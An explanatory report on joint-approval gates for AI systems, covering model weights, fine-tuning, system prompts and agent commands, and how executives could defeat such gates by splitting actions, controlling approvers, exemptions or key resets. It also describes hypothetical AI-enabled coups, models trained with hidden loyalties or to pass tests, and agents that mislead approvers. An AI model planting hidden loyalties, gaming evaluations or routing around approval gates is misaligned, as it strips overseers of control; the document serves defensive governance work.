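# Joint approval for powerful AI: which actions to gate, and how splitting and standing mandates get around the gate

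## What is joint approval, and what does it guard in an AI system?

Joint approval is a rule that an action may go ahead only if two or more people consent to it. Banks use it for vaults, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and computer security staff for commands that could wreck a system or expose its contents. Security writers also call it multi-party authorization or, when two people are required, the two-person rule. The gate is the point where the system holds an action until the required people approve it.

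A company that builds AI could require joint approval to copy a model, retrain it, change its standing instructions, release it, or give it a command with large consequences. Some of the reasons, such as preventing theft and error, are familiar from other industries. A newer worry is that one person or a small group, quite possibly at the top of the organisation, could use a powerful AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Whether joint approval stops them depends on which actions require it and how much each approval covers. They can split a harmful plan into steps that each look acceptable (salami-slicing), and one broad approval given in advance (a standing mandate) can cover every later command.

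### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to find out what a criminal could get from her company's model. She needs a guardrail-free copy, one without the training or filters that make the model refuse harmful requests. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that developers make each such copy only for a particular evaluation and perhaps delete it afterwards. They also suggest that access could require permission from several people.

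The engineer files a request that names the model, the purpose, the machine, the people who will use the copy and the date it will be deleted. The two colleagues who receive the request should also see the script that will make the copy, because otherwise they can judge only what she chose to include. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a demanding standard for this step in its catalogue of security controls. Under the entry *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, two qualified people approve and implement a change, both have the expertise to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it.

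Each colleague then signs with a cryptographic key that nobody else holds. The signature should cover the exact script and a fingerprint of the model, a short string computed from the whole model file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the engineer edits the script after the second signature, the signatures no longer match and the gate stays shut.

The system now runs that script once, on that machine. The engineer has not gained a general right to copy models. NIST calls this principle least privilege, which means that people, and programs acting for them, get only the access their assigned tasks require.

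Finally, the system logs the request, the material the approvers saw, their decisions and what it then did. The log should also include refusals, since someone turned down by two approvers may look for two others. The log needs protection too. A NIST control, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

### What counts as joint approval, and what does not

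NIST calls joint approval "dual authorization". Control AC-3(2) in *SP 800-53* directs an organisation to enforce it for the privileged commands or other actions that the organisation lists. The mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute", and their stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. The control also advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of delay where public safety needs an immediate response.

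NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* sets a stricter standard for the two approvers. Each must be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand, so a signature from someone who cannot follow the request does not count. NIST's entry for *two-person control* describes an older idea, in which two competent people watch the material continuously. That definition suits a warhead, where the danger is that someone might be alone with it. It also suits an engineer with several hours of direct access to a model's files, because approval at the start of the session does not control what she does later in it.

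Separation of duties, which is often used alongside joint approval, divides a process so that no one person can carry out every stage. NIST's control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights to match. One of its examples is that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. Davidson and colleagues apply the idea to training. In their scheme, one team writes the specification of how a model should behave, another writes the general code that turns specifications into training data, another produces the data for this model, and another trains it. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to plant a hidden loyalty in the model. But a single person may still control a whole stage, and someone working alone at the last stage can ruin the work of all the others. Joint approval adds a second person at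 the same stage. Collusion defeats both arrangements. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this for code review, where two people could conspire to write and approve bad code.

Advice is weaker than either. A safety committee may advise firmly against releasing a model, and the chief executive may release it anyway. The difference between joint approval and advice shows when the second person says nothing, because the action then waits under joint approval but goes ahead under an advisory arrangement.

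Review after the fact comes too late for some actions. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, argues this for AI agents, systems that plan and act through software tools over many steps with little supervision. If a rule must never be broken, his design enforces it at a gate before the action or during execution, rather than relying on an audit afterwards. In 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task, no action broke such a rule as long as the software tested for violations perfectly. Violations rose when he added errors to the tests or to their enforcement. The task was artificial, so the result only illustrates the design, and Besanson warns that if a rule is badly written, auditors will check the system against the wrong standard.

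Later review is still useful. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing patterns of use, since some misuse shows only across many sessions. They add that such review helps significantly only where a power-seeker would need many bad responses from the model, and in a military system one might be enough.

### How many must agree

Under an M-of-N rule for joint approval, the gate opens when any M of the N named approvers consent. The rule requires unanimity when M equals N, and a single approver is enough when M is 1. A dishonest requester needs M approvals, and N − M + 1 refusals are enough to stop her.

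To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose three approvers each have a 10% chance of approving a bad request and a 10% chance of being unreachable when a good one arrives.

| Rule | Bad request passes | Good request passes without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

These figures, which favor requiring two of three approvals, assume that the approvers err independently. Three people who answer to the same manager, or who all rely on the same misleading summary, do not err independently. If their errors coincide completely, a bad request has a 10% chance of passing under every one of these rules.

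It also matters whether the requester can count as one of the approvers. If she can, a rule that any one approver may agree is no gate, because she can approve her own request. Otherwise it is a weak two-person rule, because she can choose the colleague on the list most likely to agree.

### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model does what its developers want. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model on other machines, where the developer's gates don't apply. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published, and the same is true of stolen weights. Preventing theft is difficult. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from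 NIST's catalogue to protect weights against 31 feasible lines of attack by organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects an organisation could put these controls in place in six to twelve months.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It can teach a model medical vocabulary or remove its refusals. Davidson and colleagues consider it an awkward problem because any fine-tuning run could produce a model that acts against its specification, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time in ordinary research.

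A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in everyday language, that the operator places before every conversation to shape the model's behaviour without any training. Editing it doesn't change the weights, so a check of the model's fingerprint wouldn't detect the edit, even if it made the model favour one person's orders over everyone else's.

Deployment means making a model available for use, even if only to the developer's own staff. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. Davidson and colleagues have a particular reason to agree, because a model that the public never sees may be helping to build its successors and could pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

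The last item is commands, which matter once the model is an agent. A chatbot answers a question with text that a person must still act on, but an agent with the right tools can move money or change a computer network itself. A single sentence from its user may therefore be the last human decision before something happens. Which of all these actions to gate is a separate question, since gating every one would stop most work.

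### Four threats, and why one gate may not stop them all

A two-person rule helps against an outside thief who has stolen one employee's password, because he then needs a second employee's password. It does nothing if he can take the weights from a backup that the gate does not cover. Against an outside thief, gating every route to the weights matters more than the number of approvers.

NIST wrote dual authorization to guard against the lone insider, who has legitimate access and knows the routine. The colleague of equal rank who must also approve his action has no special reason to do him a favour, and rotating the duty makes it harder for him to cultivate someone who would.

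That reasoning fails for a senior executive or official. Davidson and colleagues consider people at this level the most significant threat, since they may already hold the necessary permissions or may simply demand them. An executive can appoint the approvers and dismiss those who refuse. Rotating the approvers helps little if they all owe their jobs to the same executive, who can also change the rule that governs the gate. NIST's catalogue has a partial remedy, mandatory access control, which can bar users from changing access rules, whatever other rights they have. A gate can constrain executives only if changing its rule requires at least as much independent consent as the actions it guards, and if some of the approvers are people the executive cannot remove.

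A misbehaving AI agent raises different problems. It may act far faster than anyone can read, and it often works with permissions borrowed from a human user, so checking only whose account is in use won't reveal anything wrong. It may also have written the summary the approvers rely on. Besanson describes another route, in which a restriction is lost when one agent hands a task to another. He proposes that restrictions pass down with the task and that the second agent may do only what both agents are authorized to do. A developer who has solved all these problems may still have done nothing about the executive, who can give an obedient agent a harmful order through the proper channel.

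### The people who could refuse

The political case for joint approval starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. South Korean commanders refused during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing a greater catastrophe. Officials can also resist quietly by working slowly. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that needed society's cooperation to govern and handed power back after discontent had spread widely.

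Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. Company executives could build systems that pass every test but secretly serve the executives, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for their own use. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand. Their argument also depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, a level they judged to be far beyond the systems available in April 2025.

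Joint approval would give a few people the power to refuse that soldiers and officials used to have. It is a rather weak replacement, because an army contains thousands of people who might refuse, while a gate has two or three, perhaps chosen by the person they are supposed to restrain. But a gate may make a single refusal more effective. Davidson, following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains military coups as struggles over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a tenth of an army can win if the others believe that everyone else has already joined the coup. A soldier who refuses alone achieves little, whereas under a rule that all approvers must agree, any one of them can stop the action without knowing what the others will do.

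A leader may try to abolish the gate first. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they argue that no single person can remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight, and that leaders may never attempt a takeover if no clear opportunity arises. How hard the gate is to abolish then depends largely on who wrote the rule. Forethought suggests multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons and wants legislatures to set the rules for these systems. Its reason is that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs them, and the government could rescind it at any point.

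## How do you decide which actions need more than one approver?

The staff of an AI company take thousands of actions a day, and requiring a second approver slows every action it applies to. Six tests help the company choose which actions to gate: how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, whether one person could otherwise do it alone, whether an approver could recognise the harm, how often the action comes up, and how urgent it is. An action need not pass all six. Large or permanent harm is the reason to want a gate, and the other four tests help the company judge whether a gate would help and how much delay it would cause.

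### Six tests

An action should be judged by the worst harm a dishonest requester could plausibly do with the approval. The usual result is a poor guide because most requests are honest. Copying a model's weights out of the company could do enough harm to meet this test, but correcting the spelling on a help page could not. In its June 2026 proposals for regulation, the AI company Anthropic (2026) lists both the unauthorized removal of a powerful model's weights and deliberate, malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

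Publishing weights also meets the test of permanence, since nobody can recall the copies. Changing the system prompt in an internal trial does not, if someone kept the old prompt and can restore it in minutes. When an action transfers power, the company should also ask who could still reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing authority to AI systems is not a permanent loss of control while people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Suppose a government gives one official sole command of the drones that guard its capital. Reversing that might take a one-line configuration change, but the official might already have arrested the people with the authority to order it.

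If an administrator can copy the weights with her own login, requiring a second approver takes away her power to do it alone. Another approver may add little to a release if separate teams must test the model, package it and put it on the servers, because several people can already object. This can change as AI takes over the work. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who directs a workforce of AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI, without any other human knowing. For military AI, they would accept orders that pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or orders that several high-ranking officials approve, possibly with a judicial veto.

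Whether an approver could recognise the harm depends on what the request shows. If someone asks to send a full copy of the weights to a server outside the company, the destination alone should prompt questions. A request to search a widely used program for security flaws is much harder to judge. Davidson and colleagues point out that people must find flaws before they can fix them, so defensive work can look much like preparation for an attack. Some political misuse is likewise hard to distinguish from lawful activity such as lobbying. An approver who cannot tell the good request from the bad one will probably approve both. The company can sometimes make such requests easier to judge by requiring more detail, such as who will receive the list of flaws and when they will fix them.

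Many actions that look dangerous individually happen too often for two people to approve each one. A company might move weights to a new data centre a few times a year, so two people can spend an afternoon reviewing each move. They cannot do that for every command a coding agent runs. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes an AI monitor that, for more than 90% of the company's employees, checks at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. The monitor flags about 10,000 items a week. Software filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the full transcripts. If a second person spent $200 worth of time on every flagged item, the reviews would cost $2 million a week.

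A planned release passes the urgency test because it can wait until tomorrow, but cutting off an agent that is breaking into another company's network cannot wait. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers such emergencies in three places. For privileged commands, it only asks organisations to weigh the danger of delay. For moving or deleting audit records, it states outright that organisations do not require two people when an immediate response is needed to protect public or environmental safety. It also describes an audited override, which lets people in named roles bypass automated access controls under conditions the organisation has defined, such as a threat to human life.

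Someone seeking power could try to exploit an emergency exemption. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state has his AI systems attack critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. A safer exemption lets one person stop or restrict a system but requires two to restart it or widen its powers. If a hospital or a power grid relies on the system, a sudden stop could itself cause an emergency, so the company could let one person switch to a tested backup but do nothing else alone.

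### A simple cost rule

Most of these tests fit into one comparison. A company should gate an action if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that a request is harmful, d is the chance that a second approver stops a harmful request, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of one review, including the delay. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, a second approver stops half of the harmful ones, and each review costs $200. If a harmful request would cause a $100 million loss, each review saves $5,000 on average, so the gate is well worth having. If the loss would be only $1 million, each review saves $50 on average, so the gate costs more than it saves. The gate breaks even at a loss of $4 million.

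An approver's ability to recognise harm can matter as much as the size of the loss. With $100 million at stake, an approver who stops only one in a hundred harmful requests saves an average of $100 per review, but each review costs $200. Adding that approver would make people at the company feel safer, but the company would lose an average of $100 per review.

How often an action is requested affects the rule through d and c. More requests make the queue longer, so reviewers look less closely, which lowers d, and requests wait longer, which raises c. If d and c stayed the same, frequency wouldn't matter, because a thousand requests would multiply the savings and the costs equally.

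The formula also treats p as fixed, although a gate can change it. Some people who would have misused their access will not file a request that a colleague must read, so the gate prevents more loss than the formula shows. Others will find an ungated way to do the same thing. Stopping their first request does not prevent the loss, so d should be the chance that the approver prevents it altogether.

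### Where the rule breaks down

No company knows p for the requests that matter most. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power with AI, and they recommend safeguards despite that uncertainty. A clean record only puts an upper limit on p. If a company has handled 10,000 requests and found none harmful, it can be 95% confident that p is below about 3 in 10,000, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of requests. In the example with $100 million at stake, the gate pays for itself whenever p exceeds 1 in 250,000. To show that p is lower than that, the company would need about 750,000 requests without a harmful one, and it would have to be sure it hadn't missed any. Even then, the estimate might no longer apply after a new chief executive arrives.

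The loss from a seizure of power has no agreed dollar value. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely and, if their country led the world in AI, might effectively gain control of the rest of the world. If L is set at $100 trillion and the other numbers stay the same, the rule requires a gate for any request with more than a 1 in 250 billion chance of leading to that outcome, which could include ordinary emails. If the company counts only its own losses, L leaves out the harm to almost everyone who would suffer.

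The rule therefore suits theft, fraud and mistakes, where past cases give some idea of the loss. For seizures of power, the company does better to ask whether an action could give someone lasting control that others could not reverse, and whether a second person would have a fair chance of recognising this. If both answers are yes, it should gate the action without waiting for a credible estimate of p. The burden of approval then mainly affects how many approvers to use and how quickly they must answer.

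### Gate almost everything, or only a few actions?

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued for two-party control over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In this design, nobody has permanent access to the environments that matter most to the running service. An engineer who needs access must ask a coworker and give a business reason, and any access granted is temporary. Anthropic said that major technology companies already used this pattern widely and that new AI companies could adopt it without large resources.

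The best argument for gating access this broadly is that nobody has to predict which command will do the damage. Someone with permanent access to the training computers could copy a half-finished model, alter the training data or disable a safety test. If a company requires joint approval only for copying, that person can still do the other two alone. Gating access also disrupts work less than it might seem, because one approval covers a period of access and the engineer can then work normally. The drawback is that the coworker gives approval before seeing what the engineer will do.

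A narrower position would reserve joint approval for a few irreversible actions, such as publishing weights or giving an AI system control of weapons. The company would then have only a handful of requests a month, so it could send each one to senior people, including some from outside, and give them days to examine it. A short list may also last longer. Davidson and colleagues argue that overly cautious rules can greatly reduce productivity, which makes them harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeker to remove. An executive who wants to abolish a gate that annoys everyone will find allies across the company, but will have a harder time justifying the removal of one that only stops people from publishing weights.

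The narrow position is risky because an irreversible event may depend on earlier changes that looked easy to undo. Davidson and colleagues want several people to review all the code used in developing a model, because that code could give the model a hidden loyalty. The company could correct any line of that code the day it was written, but once an army is using the model, a correction may come too late.

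Anthropic's public description of its own practice is now narrower than its 2023 recommendation. According to the February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and "other sensitive resources". The stated purpose is to make it harder to reach the weights through a single point of compromise, such as one hijacked account. "Other sensitive resources" could cover a few systems or many, and the company redacted part of the entry for public safety reasons.

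The report also excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats these protections are meant to stop. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access. That definition includes the people who use the gate for their work. A second approver might still catch one of them, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections would.

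Anthropic seems to rely increasingly on monitoring to guard against insiders. According to its safety roadmap as of October 19, 2026, the company aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. These records could reveal that an engineer had misused an approved session, but they would not require her to get anyone's consent before acting. A chief executive could also presumably ignore an alert more easily than a missing signature.

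The broad and narrow positions are compatible because they address different threats. Having a coworker approve timed access takes so little effort that a company can require it almost everywhere, and it stops a thief who has only one password. Restraining a chief executive requires approvers with more time and independence, whom a company can provide only for a short list of actions.

### Changing the gate itself

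Even the shortest list of actions that need joint approval must include changes to the approval process itself. If copying the weights requires three signatures but one administrator can edit the list of signatories, that administrator can in practice get the weights copied alone.

Adding approvers without raising the threshold can weaken the gate, even though it may look like a safeguard. In the earlier example, where each approver had a 10% chance of approving a bad request, a rule that any two of three must agree let 2.8% of bad requests through. If the administrator adds seven more approvers of the same kind, keeps the threshold at two, and the requester may ask all ten, the figure rises to 26.4%. Lowering the threshold also weakens the gate but is easier to notice.

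Exemptions are harder to spot because the gate still works for everyone else. An administrator who exempts "scheduled maintenance" can leave every approver in place but act alone by scheduling the action as maintenance. Someone who can issue or reset the approvers' cryptographic keys doesn't need an exemption, since he can sign in their names. If he can also switch off the log, he may leave no record of having done so.

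NIST's dual authorization for system changes can extend to operational procedures, so a company can protect the written rule in the same way as the software that enforces it. For logs, NIST would let only some privileged users manage the logging tools, because people under audit might interfere with them. It also suggests storing the records on a physically separate system. Its two-person requirement for logs covers moving and deleting records, so the company should add a similar requirement for switching logging off. Otherwise a wrongdoer could prevent the records from being created.

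Mandatory access control can forbid users to change access rules, but NIST allows an organisation to exempt trusted users from some or all of the restrictions. Although least privilege still applies to these users, anyone who can add users to this group can get around the restrictions, so adding a user is another change to the gate.

Changes to the gate should require as much independent consent as the actions behind it. The existing approvers should decide, everyone on the list should receive notice, and the change should take effect only after a waiting period, so that nobody can weaken the gate and take a gated action the same day. These changes are rare and seldom urgent, so the delay does little harm. The main exception is replacing an approver who resigns or falls ill, and the company can prepare for that by naming substitutes in advance. These requirements must also apply to any change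 to the requirements themselves, because otherwise someone seeking power would start by changing them.

### When one superior controls every approver

If a company adopts all of this but its chief executive appoints and can dismiss every approver, the gate still provides most of its protection against an outside thief or a dishonest engineer, but it may provide very little against the executive.

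If a gate requires M consents and an executive controls k of the approvers, he must persuade M − k people who do not depend on him. If k is at least M, he doesn't need to persuade anyone. Under a rule that any three of five must agree, an executive who controls two approvers still needs one independent consent. Blocking a request takes three refusals, so his two approvers also cannot by themselves stop a request to restore a safeguard he wants gone.

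An executive who controls all five may still meet some resistance. Suppose a rule requires two signatures, and one employee in ten would sign an order giving him a private model without guardrails. If he appoints approvers at random and dismisses everyone who refuses, he will need twenty appointments on average to find two who sign. The eighteen who refused will know what he asked for, and some may tell the board or the press. But real executives don't appoint at random, and one who filled the posts years ago with people who owe him their careers may get both signatures within an hour.

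Davidson and colleagues give an example of a leader who would not attempt a takeover without a clear opportunity. He considers a coup only after a superintelligent model without guardrails tells him that seizing power would best serve his aims and gives him a plan that lets him deny serious wrongdoing. Requiring joint approval to use that model could prevent the conversation. The scenario is plausible, though nobody can say how common such leaders are, and the requirement offers no protection against a leader who already aims to seize power.

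To give people outside the executive's control a say, Davidson and colleagues suggest strong, independent boards and contracts that let governments and AI companies veto each other's most dangerous projects or deployments. Regulators could also require approval before certain kinds of development. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. Since April 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. This reduces management's control over who reviews its work, but it is a much weaker power than being able to stop a deployment.

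Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so an outside approver whom the president can dismiss is a poor check on a project that serves the president. An approver answerable to the legislature or a court would be safer. Outside approvers also need their own technical staff, because if the executive's engineers explain every request to them, they will learn only what the executive wants them to know.

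## What should be gated around model weights and training?

A company that wants joint approval over its model weights can't require it for every reading, because a computer running the model reads them constantly. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word, and the computer has to read the weights again for each one. A single copy producing 50 tokens a second does this about 4.3 million times a day. The company therefore has to gate whatever makes reading the weights possible, as well as the training that changes them.

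### What two people can approve

Suppose the company serves its model to customers from a few thousand servers. Two people can approve the program that runs the model, and the servers can block any other program from reading the weights. The approved program then reads them as often as it needs to.

The company can enforce that choice by encrypting the weights and giving a server the decryption key only after the server proves it is running the approved program. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends a strong version called confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip generates the key and never releases it, so even an administrator with full control of the server wouldn't have it. The sealed part runs only code that people have audited and signed, and this code can output the model's answers but not its weights. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology too immature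 for production use on AI chips.

Some work has to be done by a person. For example, an engineer tracing a fault may need to run her own code on the weights for an afternoon, which calls for the timed access described earlier. Copying the weights to a new data centre needs its own approval. Export, which means taking data out of the secure facility, also needs separate approval, because a second copy in the same guarded room is much less dangerous than one on a disk in somebody's bag.

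These gates depend on one another. Requiring five signatures to copy a model is pointless if an engineer can extract its weights alone with another program. RAND gives the example of a program that reads out one weight at a time. It looks harmless, but an engineer can run it repeatedly until she has the whole model.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their advice to describe five levels of security for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND offers the levels as a rough measure, and no certification backs them. They remain RAND's baseline for weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the know-how behind the models.

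| Level | Attackers it should stop | What needs more than one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nothing |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Nothing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Updates to sensitive code; each new copy of the full weights |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Also physical access to the machines, where even two people are not enough without further checks |
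| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Also any work on the system, and any removal of information from an isolated network |

At level 2, RAND defines the "sensitive interactions" that the higher levels protect: direct access to the weights, code that can access the weights, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. The last item covers people who never access the weights but could edit the list of who can. For these interactions, level 2 requires a physical security key and a log that nobody can edit, but one person can still act alone. RAND says this level is not designed to stop insiders.

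Joint approval starts at level 3. At least two people must approve every update to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can get around the rule by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each time someone sets up a new copy of the full weights, and the approval fixes the number of copies in advance. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies. Up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out.

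The insiders RAND considers at this level include disgruntled employees. A chief executive is harder to guard against, because the security chief who must approve each copy of the weights usually works for him.

Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between someone proposing a change to the code around the weights and the change taking effect. RAND's reason is that an attacker who has hijacked several employees' computers could otherwise use them to both propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay gives the real employees a chance to notice what someone has done in their names.

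Two other measures at level 4 are relevant to senior insiders. The security team can veto, in practice as well as on paper, decisions that could weaken security, even commercially important ones. And if employees suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official, they have instructions for reporting it outside the company, for example to the FBI. The veto could stop an executive who wants to loosen the gate, but its strength depends on how well the security team is protected from dismissal, which RAND does not discuss.

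At level 5, nobody works on the system alone, and several people must approve any information leaving the isolated network, including printed documents. RAND allows no procedure for recovering lost keys. This also removes an easy target, since whoever controls key recovery can often open everything without the usual approvers. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page by a non-profit that works with AI companies on reaching the level, still says current best practice falls short of it.

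RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A small group helps joint approval because it makes fewer requests and its members can examine each one properly. The drawback is that if only 20 people understand the system well enough to approve a copy, they probably work together every day and report to the same manager.

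RAND wrote the levels to prevent theft and left protection against tampering with the model out of scope. This gap matters a great deal for seizures of power, because a company could meet every requirement while its chief executive has the model retrained to obey him.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to turn level 5 into requirements that a company could build towards. Their preliminary draft, published in March, is meant to protect models from tampering as well as theft. It adds instructions to the security controls in NIST's catalogue, including the one on dual authorization described earlier.

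Under the draft, a company lists the actions that need two people, with emphasis on operations involving its most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a custodian, someone from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone, or by using software that waits for both approvals. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that house the system.

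The weights sit in sealed parts of the network, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Nobody may write code interactively there. An engineer who wants to try something on the weights must first submit the program for testing and signing, so approvers have a fixed version to examine. Connections out of the sealed area are physically too slow to carry a full model in a useful amount of time. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted disks, which a company can gate more easily than network traffic.

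Signing each program is not enough to prevent data extraction. The draft warns of "composition attacks", in which someone extracts data by combining individually authorized operations, a form of splitting at the level of computer instructions. It suggests that the hardware check the sequence of operations as well as each signature.

The main weakness for restraining executives is that the company decides which models the rules cover and which actions need two people. An executive who wants a model for himself could try to keep it off the list of covered models. Adding a model to that list or removing one should therefore require as much independent consent as copying a model.

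### What developers claim, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's two-person rule for access to weights is a level 3 practice under RAND's security levels. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated ones, so a company can adopt one of a level's requirements without achieving the security that the level describes.

Companies' involvement in writing standards is also weak evidence of their own practices. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO, but add that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. Nor does being listed show that any of these companies requires two signatures to copy its weights.

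Outsiders can learn the rule from a company's own statement, but not whether an administrator can skip it, how often the approvers refuse, or whether a forgotten backup sits outside the gate. RAND's level 3 includes a better test, in which the company gives a skilled outside team its code, its designs and an employee's login, and the team tries to reach the weights. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar test for seizures of power, in which a designated team would try, under realistic conditions, to obtain a model without guardrails and to plant a hidden loyalty.

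A test of joint approval could go further and give the team two logins, to see whether two colluding employees could succeed. It could also have a senior executive tell an administrator that the matter is urgent and the second signature can wait. Many gates that would withstand a hacker might fail that test, and the company would find out without suffering a real breach.

Under the draft SL5 Standard, a company's own chief security officer or site manager may accredit its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It may give some assurance against theft, since the company loses money if a rival steals its model. But it gives very little against misuse by the chief executive, because the certifier depends on the person the gate is meant to stop.

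### Why fine-tuning is harder

A fine-tuning run can remove a model's guardrails or give the model a hidden loyalty to someone. Davidson and colleagues call for more research on defending against both.

Protecting the weights from theft doesn't solve this. RAND describes a way for researchers to fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. They send in data and get back only the model's outputs and the signals that training uses to correct errors. With this setup, a researcher would struggle to steal the model but could still train it to obey her.

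Signing the training program is not enough either, because the same program that trains a model to write better medical summaries will remove its refusals if someone feeds in examples of a model complying with harmful requests. So the approval has to cover the training data as well as the program, and a fingerprint of the dataset can show whether anyone swapped it afterwards. The draft SL5 Standard requires companies to screen data from outside for attacks, but that screening might not cover examples a dishonest employee writes inside the secure network.

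The simplest policy is to require joint approval for every run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers each start five runs a week and each review costs $200. The company would then pay for 1,000 reviews a week, or about $10 million a year. A rich company could afford that, but nearly all the requests would be dull, and the approvers would soon approve them without reading the data. By the cost rule given earlier, the money would buy little protection.

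Another policy is to gate training runs by the model's capability or by where the result will go. Fine-tuning a small model that could not help much with a coup does not need a second signature, and perhaps neither does fine-tuning a stronger model that will stay on a closed research machine until it is deleted. This policy sharply reduces the number of reviews, but the reduction will be smaller if researchers do most of their work on the newest and most capable models. It also depends on someone measuring capability honestly and on the closed machine really being closed, since a researcher can write "internal experiment" on any request.

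The company could instead let the runs proceed without approval and gate promotion, the step at which a fine-tuned model moves from its maker's experiment to wider use. If ten models a week reach that step, reviews at $4,000 each would cost only $40,000 a week. The approvers could test the finished model and see the data and code that produced it.

A promotion gate works well against hidden loyalties, because a hidden loyalty is useful only once the model reaches the army, the customers or the company's own research. But someone who removes the guardrails from a powerful model may not want to promote it. He can ask it for a plan to take over the government and get the answer before anyone thinks of a review.

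The two dangers therefore need different gates. For hidden loyalties, reviewers' time is best spent on joint approval at promotion, as long as promotion includes internal use. For guardrail removal, the company has to act before or during the run, at least for its most capable models. It could require joint approval of the program and the data, keep the resulting model on a closed machine, and log every question anyone asks it.

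Automatic tests could examine every run with little effort. Davidson and colleagues suggest logging all fine-tuning and testing each resulting model against its specification, but they caution that the fine-tuning might teach the model to pass the tests. So the people approving a promotion should see more than test scores. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and had teams try to find it. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

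### Guardrail-free models

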